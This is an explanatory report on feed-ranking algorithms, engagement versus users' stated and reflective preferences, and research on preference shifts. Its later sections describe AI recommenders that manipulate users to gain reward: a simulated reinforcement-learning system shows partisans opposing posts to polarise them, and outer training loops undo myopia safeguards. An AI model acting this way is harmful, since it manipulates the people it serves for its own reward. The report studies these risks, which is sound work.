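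The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, which in the earlier comparison with men's height is a difference of more than 3 centimetres. For political tweets alone, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own.

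A chronological list already reflects whom a person has chosen to follow, so that choice alone doesn't explain these differences. Users might still have preferred the angrier tweets from those accounts, so the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets lower than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations.

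The audit compared two lists at one moment, so it does not show whether any change in people's opinions lasted beyond the survey. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also had to judge every tweet, including those they would normally have scrolled past.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap with a different method. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American users of X about their personal values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed. The values in these posts correlated positively with the users' own (0.30 on average), but the values that X's ranking promoted from among those posts correlated negatively (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04),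 and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

One possible explanation is that X's ranking gave too much weight to replies. Users liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but this pattern was weak or absent in their replies, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, yet X's 2023 weights counted a predicted reply 27 times as much as a predicted like. The explanation is tentative because the evidence on individual engagement comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and the researchers did not test the mechanism experimentally.

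### The case for engagement

Platforms have good reasons to rely on behaviour, which they record constantly for every user. Satisfaction surveys produce orders of magnitude less data, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge. A model trained on a few survey answers may predict what a person wants less accurately than clicks do.

Behaviour is also harder to fake, since watching a ten-minute science video takes more effort than ticking a box to ask for more science. Milli and colleagues note that economists usually trust revealed preferences more than stated ones, because people's statements may not predict what they do and may reflect what they think the questioner wants to hear. Someone who asks for science but skips every science video may be describing the person they would like to be. But behaviour can be faked too, since some users click or hide posts deliberately to steer the algorithm.

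People use ranked feeds more than unranked ones. In Twitter's internal experiments, ranking increased the time users spent on the platform, and the presentation leaked from Facebook described an immediate drop in use when the company switched ranking off. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) reports that turning ranking off made the experience worse for users but made Facebook more money. If so, ranking can't simply be a way to earn more at users' expense.

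In the two-selves model, extra time on an app is weak evidence that users value it. Extra visits are better evidence, because the deliberating self decides whether to open the app. But people may not always deliberate before opening an app. More than 70% of participants in the self-control experiment said they often or always checked their phones immediately on waking, which doesn't seem like a considered decision.

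Platforms can also interpret behaviour more carefully. Facebook said in 2021 that some kinds of engagement were better signs than others of which posts people valued (CJR, *Facebook plans to show users even less political news*, 2021). *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines tolerance, when someone opens an item out of curiosity, realises it is not what they wanted and carries on anyway. Most systems record this as success. In a field test on a video platform with millions of users, treating tolerance differently from interest raised the share of users who came back the next day by up to 0.67%. The gain was small, but it did not require asking every user what they wanted.

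*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 specialists, most of them from seven large platforms. The group agreed that many platforms rank posts partly by predicted survey answers, as Facebook does, and that this can make users more likely to stay with the platform. The main obstacles are the quantity and quality of the data and the trade-offs between goals.

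### Facebook's "bad for the world" test

In Facebook's experiments with posts that users considered "bad for the world", users' survey answers conflicted with their use of Facebook. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) described the results in the *New York Times* in November 2020, when they were already circulating inside the company.

Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad for the world. The first model that demoted such posts reduced visits, so the team tried a version that covered more posts but demoted them less strongly. This version left more objectionable material in people's feeds than the first had, but it did not affect visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it. A spokesman said the company never changed the feed solely because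 of the effect on time spent.

Critics can fairly conclude that Facebook gave up some of the improvement to protect its engagement numbers. It is harder to say what users lost or gained. The survey asked whether posts were good or bad for the world, but people can think a post is bad for the world and still want to read it, as they do with gossip. The drop in visits might mean that the cleaner feed was less worth opening, or that it broke a habit users would have been glad to lose. Asking people in each group whether they were satisfied with how often they used Facebook would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Roose and colleagues do not mention such a question.

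### Ranking by what users would want on reflection

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay written for the effective altruism movement, Vendrov and Nixon propose that a recommender system should aim for what users would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate. They call this the user's "extrapolated volition".

They suggest several ways to approximate it. Once a month, a platform could show users how they divided their time between politics, sport, entertainment and education, ask for their ideal division and steer the feed towards it. Users could also describe in ordinary language their long-term goals, such as getting fit or spending more time with friends, and the system would adjust its recommendations slightly to support them. Vendrov and Nixon think controls must take little effort, because hardly anyone used the detailed settings Facebook already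 offered. The plain-language controls that Facebook introduced in October 2026 reduce that effort somewhat, but they record what users ask for at that moment, which may differ from what they would want after longer thought.

Nobody can observe what a person would want under ideal conditions, so any real system has to use a proxy. One option is to ask users once a month what they want to see, away from the feed, where the next video can't tempt them. But this also encourages the aspirational answers that make engineers distrust surveys, and a user who asks for educational videos and gets them may leave for another app.

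Milli and colleagues built a feed for each participant from the ten tweets the person most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets hostile to the other side stayed about as common. Giving people the political feed they ask for may therefore show them fewer tweets from their opponents without reducing the number of attacks on those opponents.

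The pool held only 20 tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so it may have contained few civil posts from opponents. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. But that variant adds the designers' own goal to the preferences users expressed.

Vendrov and Nixon warn that a system that filters out anger might hide justified anger, such as the response to the government's failures over Hurricane Katrina. They add that the same technology could be used to increase anger, and that a company that knows its users' long-term goals has more power over their lives. They also worry that a partial success would give people false confidence in AI systems generally.

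They estimate that better-aligned systems could add the equivalent of a million years of healthy life each year. This assumes a 1% improvement in well-being during the roughly 100 million user-years spent on large platforms annually. They call the analysis very speculative and concede in a later note in the essay that the evidence for concrete harms from recommender systems is quite weak.

Even an accurate record of users' considered wishes would partly reflect the feed's influence. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. After a few years, even a chronological feed of the accounts a user chose is partly a result of the algorithm's ranking, and the same may be true of what users say they want to see.

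## What counts as changing a preference

A preference shift is a change in what a person wants, rather than in what they know or are offered. The ideal test would give someone the same options and the same information before and after a year of using a feed, and check whether they choose differently. Nobody can run this test exactly, because people also learn things in a year, but it helps to distinguish cases that look identical in a platform's records.

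Suppose Facebook recommends a video about a local election to Ana, who has watched almost no political videos there. She watches it to the end, and a month later she is watching three political videos a day. The recommendation may have given her a taste for politics, but there are at least five other explanations.

Ana's options may have changed. If Facebook rarely showed her political videos before, she may have wanted them all along but had little chance to watch them. In that case, she would have picked the same video a year earlier if Facebook had offered it.

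Ana may have learned something from the video, perhaps that one candidate plans to close her son's school. She already cared about the school, so she now follows the election. If the plan turned out to be a false rumour, she would go back to her cooking videos.

Ana may be in a mood, perhaps from an argument with her brother or the excitement of a campaign's last weeks. A mood changes what she wants this evening, but it passes on its own. No exact number of days separates a mood from a preference, so researchers have to measure again later.

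The videos may have become a habit. Ana opens the app at breakfast, a political video starts, and she lets it run. Economists often count habit as part of preference, because using something yesterday can make it more valuable today. But people can keep doing things they would rather stop, as many participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment on phone use did. If Ana picked her videos from a list the night before and left the political ones out, habit would be a better explanation than a changed preference.

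Finally, Ana's preferences may not have changed. She may have read political news on other sites for years, and Facebook's models may have only now detected her interest. Her interest looks new on Facebook because her record of it there begins when the system first showed her a political video.

Ana's preferences have changed if, given the same list of videos and the same facts, she would have chosen cooking a year ago but now calmly and deliberately chooses politics, and still does months later. A change in what someone watches can have several explanations at once, and one can lead to another. For example, a parent who follows an election because it affects a school may come to enjoy politics itself, and will then keep watching after the school is safe.

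### How exposure could change a taste

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, put preferences and their changes into a simple formula. A list of numbers *π* represents how much a user likes each topic, and a similar list *v* represents how much of each topic a post contains. Multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results gives the user's reaction, apart from some random noise *ε*:

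reaction = *π*₁*v*₁ + *π*₂*v*₂ + … + *ε*

A new menu changes which posts Ana sees, and so which values of *v* she encounters. A passing mood can count as noise. When the system learns a taste Ana already has, it updates its estimate of *π*. Only a preference shift changes *π* itself. The formula leaves out habit and what Ana believes about a video before she watches it.

Psychologists have proposed several ways exposure could change *π*. The best documented is the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things more just from encountering them. In a 1968 class at Oregon State University, a student came to every session inside a large black bag. The other students were hostile at first but grew friendly. In a more controlled experiment, researchers repeatedly showed people pictures of made-up products with different proportions. Each additional viewing raised people's ratings of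 how attractive those proportions were by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation emphasized the product's unfamiliarity, the gain fell to 0.03.

Curmei and colleagues model the effect by moving the user's preference a fixed fraction *γ* of the way towards whatever the user has just seen:

new preference = old preference + *γ* × (post − old preference)

Suppose Ana mildly dislikes politics, at −0.2, and a purely political video has a value of 1. With *γ* at 0.1, one video moves her to −0.08 and a second to about 0.03, so she now slightly likes politics. After ten videos she is at 0.58. The formula doesn't account for boredom. Given enough videos, Ana would come to like anything the system showed her, which is hard to believe.

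Hedonic adaptation works against this, because pleasure tends to fade with repetition until people return to their usual level. In one study that Curmei and colleagues cite, listeners' enjoyment of a song dropped 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute in. In another, students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell 4.5 points in three days. If Ana adapts like this, her interest in politics returns to its old level whatever Facebook recommends. But these studies lasted from seconds to days, so they can't show what happens over a year of daily use.

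Conditioning is the tendency to repeat whatever brought a reward. B. F. Skinner's hungry rats pressed a button more and more often because pressing it released food. Curmei and colleagues apply the idea to feeds by assuming that a post better than Ana expected moves her preferences towards its topic and a disappointing one moves them away. They admit that this is a stretch, since Skinner's theory concerned behaviour and did not cover wants. A conditioned response could just as well be a habit as a change in preference. Their closest example from shopping is an experiment in which many participants chose between two online shops according to which offered better terms, such as cheaper or faster delivery. But people could choose the better terms without any change in taste.

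All three routes are plausible, and they lead to different predictions about Ana. Curmei and colleagues tested their formulas only in simulations and say that anyone applying them to a real system must first check them against data.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

The most direct evidence that recommendations affect what people say they like comes from laboratory experiments on displayed ratings. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues published them as *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), and an earlier version in the *DecisionsRecSys11 Proceedings* gives the details. In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. Some first read that a recommender system had predicted they would rate it 4.5, while others read a prediction of 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers.

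People who saw a predicted rating of 4.5 before watching the episode rated it 3.48 on average, compared with 2.78 for people who saw a prediction of 1.5 and 3.22 for people who saw no prediction. The gap between the high and low groups was 0.71 standard deviations, which is large compared with most effects in this field.

Other participants saw the prediction only after the episode had finished. Their ratings differed by about as much, at 3.43 and 2.88, even though a prediction shown then cannot have changed how much they enjoyed watching. The researchers concluded that the prediction probably serves as an anchor when people work out their rating, a starting point from which they adjust too little.

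But when the researchers described the system as an early test version whose predictions were tentative, the gap shrank to 3.08 against 2.83, too small to distinguish from chance. People seem to have treated a credible prediction as a hint about what their own reaction should be.

In the second experiment, the researchers raised or lowered a working recommender system's real predictions by 1.5 points. This moved ratings too, while unaltered predictions had no detectable effect. In the third, 61 people rated jokes while seeing predictions that the researchers had shifted by up to 1.5 points either way. On average, ratings moved by 0.35 points for every point of distortion.

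These results are better evidence of distorted answers than of changed tastes. The test of timing supports this reading, as does an experiment that Cosley and colleagues published in 2003, in which people re-rated films they had already rated. They largely repeated their earlier ratings when they saw no prediction, but moved towards a prediction that was a point too high or too low. To show a preference shift, Adomavicius and colleagues would have had to bring viewers back some weeks later and see whether those who had seen a predicted rating of 4.5 were more likely to choose another episode.

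A distorted rating can still cause harm because the system learns from it. If Ana would rate a joke 3 and the system wrongly predicts 4, she may rate it 3.35 after seeing the prediction. The system then records an error of 0.65 instead of 1, so it looks more accurate than it is and recommends more jokes of that sort. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, call this contamination of users' stated preferences "preference pollution". Facebook doesn't show a predicted rating next to each post, so the experiments apply more directly to sites like Netflix or Amazon.

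### Being shown a film and being told it is good

Recommendations also change what people choose, and can do so without changing anyone's taste. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tried to separate two of the ways this could happen. A recommendation brings a film to someone's attention, which changes the options they consider, and it also gives them reason to think they will like it.

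The experiment ran in 2021 on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each user, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and went down the list three at a time, randomly assigning one film from each three to a control set, one to an exposure-only set and one to a recommendation set. The three sets were therefore about equally suited to that user. Films in the control set got no special treatment. Films in the exposure-only set could appear in a survey that showed the title and poster and asked what rating the user expected to give and how sure they were. Only films in the recommendation set could appear among the site's "top picks", shown with their predicted ratings.

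Over six months, the 1,006 users in the main analysis watched about 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the exposure-only films and 3.0% of the recommended ones. Recommending a film also raised the chance that a user would visit the page with its trailer, cast and synopsis by 4.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%, while exposure alone had no such effect. When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and brought the rating they expected to give it closer to the site's prediction.

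The comparison is imperfect because a film on the home page is more prominent than one in a survey. About a third of the invited users enrolled, and all of them had already rated more than 100 films. In a revised version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues (2024) report that information still mattered more than exposure, particularly for less experienced users.

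MovieLens users more than doubled their viewing of recommended films, but information and attention can explain the whole increase. The study's design could not have detected a general change in taste. If a user had come to love westerns during those six months, viewing of westerns would have risen equally in all three sets, leaving the differences between the sets unchanged.

The researchers also found that watching a film made users more certain about similar films. Someone who tries one western and then watches five more may therefore have discovered that westerns suit their existing taste. A platform's records would look the same if the first western had changed that taste.

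### Random posts on an Indian platform

A more demanding test is to remove the ranking and see whether people's behaviour changes when the feed does. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports such a test on an Indian platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. The paper gives the platform the pseudonym TipTop. From February 2023, around 2 million randomly chosen users got posts drawn at random from everything available in their language. Around 6 million others kept the usual feed, which TipTop ranked to maximise the time people spent on it. Kalra analysed 231,814 active users of the Hindi version.

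The study focused on "toxic" posts, mainly because of hostility towards India's Muslim minority. Kalra identified them with Perspective, a Google tool that scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to drive people out of a discussion, and counted any post above 0.2 as toxic. The table gives the average effects of random posts in the first month.

| Outcome | Change from the ranked feed |
|---|---|
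| Time on the platform | −35% |
| Posts viewed | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | −20% |
| Chance of sharing a toxic post once seen | +18% |

The control group saw 19 toxic posts per person in the month, and the group shown random posts saw about five fewer. Much of that reduction came from people using TipTop less. The Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of a talk by Kalra, *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), attributes the reduction mainly to lower use among people more interested in toxic posts.

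If users shared a fixed proportion of the posts they saw, toxic shares would also have fallen by 27%. They fell by less because users shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. (Dividing the two averages gives a rise of about 10%. The reported 18% probably comes from calculating the ratio for each user first.) The rise was greatest among users whose feeds had been the most toxic before the experiment. They also cut the number of posts they viewed by 23%, more than anyone else, and reported spending more time on other apps.

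Random selection raised exposure from 10 toxic posts a month to about 13 for users whose feeds had contained the fewest, yet these users did not share more of them. Kalra takes these results as evidence that users have stable tastes. People who liked toxic posts looked for them elsewhere or engaged more with the few they got, while people who didn't like them ignored the extra ones.

Kalra then estimated how far users follow their feeds, using a model in which the toxic proportion of what a person shares, *s*, depends on the toxic proportion of the feed, *q*, and on the person's own taste, *p*:

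*s* = *q*^*θ* × *p*^(1 − *θ*)

If *θ* is 0, what people share depends only on their taste, and if it is 1, they share whatever mix the feed contains. Kalra estimates *θ* at 0.16. For someone whose taste and feed are both 10% toxic, halving the toxic proportion of the feed would lower the toxic proportion of their shares only from 10% to about 9%.

The model assumes that a user's taste, *p*, never changes. The influence it measures comes from people looking to the feed for what their social group considers acceptable, and it treats any other variation as temporary "moods". So the estimate of 0.16 describes how strongly people stick to their earlier sharing. The model assumes that fixed taste is the reason, but habit would fit the same numbers. Users mostly share TipTop posts on WhatsApp, and someone who forwards a political post to the same group every morning might continue for a month out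 of routine.

Kalra's results on behaviour also cover only one month, a short time for tastes to change, and for many users the feed changed only slightly. Three extra toxic posts over four weeks would be a weak treatment even if mere exposure changes preferences in the way Curmei and colleagues model. The random feed ran until the end of 2023, and surveys of more than 8,000 users afterwards found no difference in political attitudes, with enough precision to rule out effects of 5 percentage points. Those surveys make a large hidden change less likely, though the people with random feeds had also been using the platform less.

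A trial that removes ranking also can't show where users' tastes came from. Someone who learned to like coffee at an office with a free machine will still want coffee a month after leaving the job. TipTop's ranking may have increased some users' appetite for hostile posts before February 2023, or it may only have responded to an appetite they already had when they joined. Kalra measured their tastes by what they had seen and shared under that ranking, so the result would be the same in either case. A platform could distinguish the two by assigning new users to a ranked or random feed from the day they join, keeping them there for a year or more, and then giving everyone the same posts to choose from. Kalra's sample contained only people who had joined before the experiment began.

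### When a shift is objectionable

Suppose such an experiment did find that ranking had given people like Ana a lasting taste for politics. Whether that is good or bad for them depends partly on which preferences we judge it by, the ones they had before or the ones they have now. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), researchers scored simulated recommender systems both ways. One system, trained without a penalty for changing its users, scored 7.49 by the preferences users ended up with and −0.08 by the preferences they started with. Another, trained with such a penalty, scored 5.28 and 6.21. A company that asked its users today whether they liked their feeds would pick the first system, even though the same users would have picked the second a year earlier.

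A person's earlier preferences don't automatically take priority over their later ones. People who learn to love opera, for example, rarely wish they hadn't. Philosophers have therefore tried to distinguish good changes from bad ones by how the preference arose or by the person's attitude to it.

Jon Elster took up the first approach in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. People adjust their wants to fit what they can get, without noticing. This differs from deliberately training yourself to be content with little, and from learning what you like by trying the alternatives. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option comes back, whereas someone who has tried both options usually keeps their view.

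Elster's idea fits some changes to Facebook well. When strangers' videos gradually replace friends' posts in a user's feed, the user may say they no longer care about the friends' posts. If Facebook brought those posts back and the user wanted them after all, the indifference was sour grapes, and a survey taken before the posts returned would have misled the company. The idea fits Ana less well because Facebook added an option to her feed, so if anything is wrong with her new taste, it has to be something other than sour grapes.

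Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers another test. People have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants the craving not to move them to act, while a willing addict is content with it. On this view, Ana's interest in politics is fully her own if she is glad to have it and wants it to guide what she does. If she watches every day but wishes she could stop caring, she is closer to the unwilling addict. The writer who found Instagram's Reels absorbing and felt guilty about watching them was in a similar but milder position.

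But a feed might also change what people endorse. After a year of watching videos by people who follow politics every hour, Ana may come to admire that way of living and approve of her own new habits. Frankfurt was prepared to accept this, because he thought what matters is whether people identify with a desire, however they came by it. John Christman argued in 1991 that the history matters too. He held, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if they would not have resisted the way it developed, had they been paying attention and able to think clearly about it.

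Any such test faces the objection that everyone's preferences come from outside. Parents choose a child's first language, food and often religion before the child can agree to any of it. Schools, friends and fashion shape many of the child's other preferences. No one has a set of preferences untouched by influence that a feed could corrupt. And if giving someone a new preference were wrong in itself, it would be wrong to teach a child to enjoy reading.

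This objection shows that Facebook's having shaped Ana's taste isn't enough to give her a complaint. Some influences are still open to criticism, though, just as some upbringings are. Parents who teach a daughter that the outside world is dangerous, so that she will never want to leave home, have done something wrong even if she grows up content. They have kept her from learning about the alternatives, and their method would fail if she understood it.

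The same questions apply to a feed. Parents usually have some idea of what would be good for their child. A formula that adds up predicted clicks and comments includes no such idea, but neither does fashion. Ana could reasonably ask whether she still comes across anything besides politics, and whether she would keep her new interest if she knew how she got it. Perhaps the system tried thirty topics on her and kept the one that held her longest. She might not mind and keep watching, just as people keep playing tennis after remembering that they took it up to impress someone. If learning this made her want to stop, she would have a better reason to object than the mere fact that a recommendation started her interest.

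## Whether a ranking algorithm gains by changing its users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that social media algorithms, which typically maximise clicks, get more of them if they "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than if they show people what they already like. He argued that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so an algorithm gets more clicks by pushing users towards the extremes. He counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

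Training keeps whatever settings score best, so it will keep settings that change users if those score best, even if the algorithm doesn't intend anything.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff accepted that a sophisticated enough system would change its users to make them more predictable, but doubted that today's systems do. He argued that this is hard to do, and that any gain would probably be hidden by random variation and be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already want to click on. He added that a recommendation can introduce someone to a new YouTube channel, and so earn clicks on its later videos, without changing what the person wants.

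### When changing a user pays

A myopic system maximises the response to the next item, while a long-horizon system maximises the total response over many items. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of cooking posts, however many they see. They click on only 20% of the first ten outrage posts, but seeing those ten gives them a taste for outrage, and they click on 60% of the outrage posts after that.

| Posts shown | Total clicks, cooking only | Total clicks, outrage only |
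|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 13 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 30 | 56 |

A system that looks 14 or more posts ahead earns more by changing the user. A myopic system, which considers only the next post, shows cooking every time because cooking earns 0.3 and outrage earns 0.2. But if the user develops a taste for outrage somewhere else, the myopic system will switch to outrage too, because the next outrage post now earns 0.6.

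*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for a simple model in which a user can change once and never change back. If the changed user yields a higher average reward than the system could get from the unchanged one, any system that plans far enough ahead will make the change, however much reward it loses at first. Russell is a co-author of the paper.

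The size of the effect matters a lot in practice. If the new taste raised the click rate to 0.31 instead of 0.6, the system would need 110 posts to recover the clicks it lost on the first ten. A learning algorithm would be unlikely to detect such a small gain in noisy data, which is essentially Freitas-Groff's doubt.

A longer horizon can also protect users. A misleading headline gets the next click but makes people trust the feed less, so a myopic system will choose clickbait, while a long-horizon system may learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some incentives to influence people but not others.

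Facebook's ranking models mostly predict how a user will respond to one post at a time, so Russell's argument doesn't apply to them directly. They could still change people through feedback loops and through the longer tests that engineers use to tune them.

### Feedback loops

In *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, Facebook researchers Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) study what happens when a recommender system learns from users whose tastes respond slightly to what it shows them. They assume that seeing a category makes users like it a little more if they already lean towards it, and a little less if they don't. The system picks posts at random but favours those with higher predicted scores, and a parameter *β* sets how strongly.

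A common rule of this kind makes a post's chance of selection proportional to *e* raised to the power *β* × score. If political posts score 0.1 higher than cooking posts, they get 52% of the places when *β* is 1, 73% when it is 10, and over 99% when it is 50. As the user drifts towards politics, the score gap widens and the next batch contains even more political posts.

The researchers show that this process, which happens without any planning by the system, never settles under even mild drift. In their simulations, the chance that a user likes a post rises towards 1 for the favoured categories and falls towards 0 for the others, and does so faster when *β* is high. Harmful posts can take up a growing share of a user's feed even if they are rare on the platform, provided the user has some initial liking for them.

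In a test on a large video platform, they also ranked videos with borderline nudity lower for users who had consistently seen a lot of them. Those users saw fewer such videos, and their overall engagement rose by 2%. So showing them that many borderline videos had been reducing their engagement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a ranking system changes users whenever that increases engagement. The test can't show whether users' tastes had drifted or the system had given too much weight to a few clicks.

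*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) reaches a similar result for an algorithm that learns from the response to each recommendation. The algorithm treats users' tastes as fixed, but in the model they move towards whatever it shows. The more the algorithm sticks to what has worked instead of trying other things, the more it can polarise its users. The result is mathematical and uses no data from real users.

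Both models assume that people drift with the feed. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, assume instead that everyone has an innate opinion that keeps pulling them back. Suppose a user's next opinion is half innate opinion, 30% current opinion and 20% whatever the platform recommends. Someone who starts with an innate opinion of 0 and clicks on every post at position 1 will settle at about 0.29. In the model, users who notice that they have moved too far also click less, which brings them back towards where they started. Friends who keep clicking can still pass the platform's influence on to them.

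Whether a feedback loop keeps growing depends largely on whether people have a baseline to return to, and these models settle that question by assumption. In the Indian experiment with random posts, people's sharing changed little over a month. That result fits a baseline better than rapid drift, though a month is a short time to observe change.

### How a second loop can undo myopia

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a seemingly simple safeguard against deliberate influence, keeping the system myopic, is easy to break by accident. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own data, such as when a recommender system drives away the people whose clicks it predicts badly. The researchers call the incentive to cause such a shift hidden when it exists but has no effect because a myopic training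 method does not respond to it.

The researchers tested learning algorithms on a small game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. Always cooperating averages 0 points a round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. A learner trained only on the current round's points should defect, just as a myopic feed should stick to cooking posts, and ordinary learners almost always defected.

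The researchers then added an outer loop, training many learners in parallel and regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although each was still training only on the current round. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better, so the outer loop copied them. One standard algorithm failed even without an outer loop, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

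Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy news site, where seeing an article makes readers more interested in its topic, and readers who get articles they dislike visit less. With the outer loop, the system learned to predict clicks faster, and both the readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster. The outer loop increased these shifts only once the system's accuracy had passed 60%, so a weak system may look safe when a stronger one isn't. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, largely fixed the problem in the game but not on the news site.

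Facebook's A/B tests of its ranking weights work something like an outer optimization loop around its prediction models, since engineers tend to keep the weights that perform best. If one set of weights slowly changed users' tastes in a way that brought them back more often, it could perform best in the test even though each model predicts only a user's next reaction.

The comparison is loose, though, because engineers choose between a few weights and can ask why a version won, whereas the outer loop in the study copied entire models automatically. A test that runs for a few weeks also can't select a change whose benefit takes a year to appear.

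### What long-horizon systems learn in simulation

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines systems designed to plan ahead. They are trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise a system's total reward over a series of actions. The paper defines user tampering as sometimes making a different recommendation from the one the system would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on what users later want.

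In the simulation, a system recommends 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The simulation assumes that posts from the opposing side make users more partisan, and so more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a limit of 75%.

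The system spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing left-wing and centrist posts to identify the type of user. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it switched to left-wing posts, which these users now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't use this strategy on centrists because no posts could shift them. The system used the same strategy on users it hadn't been trained on.

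If the user reached the limit halfway through, the system would lose about two clicks along the way, but 15 left-wing posts would then get about 11 clicks instead of 6. A simpler method, which picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then kept showing the one that had done best, got a similar total. The planning system learned to tamper every time the researchers retrained it, even though it could have got about as many clicks without tampering.

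The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation and say that it greatly simplifies how people behave. They use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, so the simulated change could be any of these. The result shows that a standard algorithm will find and use such an effect if it is strong, but it is little evidence of how strong the effect is in real people.

### Measuring shifts against a "safe" baseline

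A company would want to know about such effects before launching a new system. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Russell, Carroll and two others proposed a way to predict them. A platform observes only which posts it offered and which ones people chose, not their preferences, so the researchers trained a model on past choices to infer each user's preferences and how they change. They could then simulate the same users with a new ranking system, one choice at a time, and predict how their preferences would change.

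To judge the result, they needed to say which changes are acceptable. They named a few "safe shifts" that they considered unlikely to do much harm, and treated large departures from these as a warning. They did not try to list the good changes. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another, which they call the natural shift, is the change that would occur if the user saw randomly chosen posts.

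The table shows how much users of four simulated systems would value what they chose, judged by three sets of preferences. The penalised systems lose points in training for moving users away from the two baselines.

| System | Preferences the system produced | Initial preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
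| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon system moved nearly all users' tastes into one region. The myopic system pushed them the same way, but less strongly, while under a random feed they drifted in the opposite direction. Penalising the long-horizon system reduced its engagement by about 30% and removed most of the damage.

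These scores come from an ideal case in which the researchers knew exactly how their simulated users worked. When they used the model trained on past choices instead, it still ranked the systems in the right order but overrated the dangerous one, giving the unpenalised long-horizon system a combined score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company using the method might therefore underestimate the harm in the cases that matter most.

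The researchers also designed the simulation so that the system would gain from manipulation, by making users' choices more predictable for some tastes than for others. Under the safe baselines, any large shift in preferences is suspect, even one that people would welcome. A system that kept everyone's preferences exactly as they were would do well on the first baseline, but few people would want it.

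### Long-horizon training at Meta

Facebook has used long-horizon training for notifications since at least 2018. Before that, it decided which push notifications to send much as it ranks posts, using a weighted sum of predicted responses. Facebook engineers wrote in the paper *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) that this method missed effects that appear long after the decision to send a notification.

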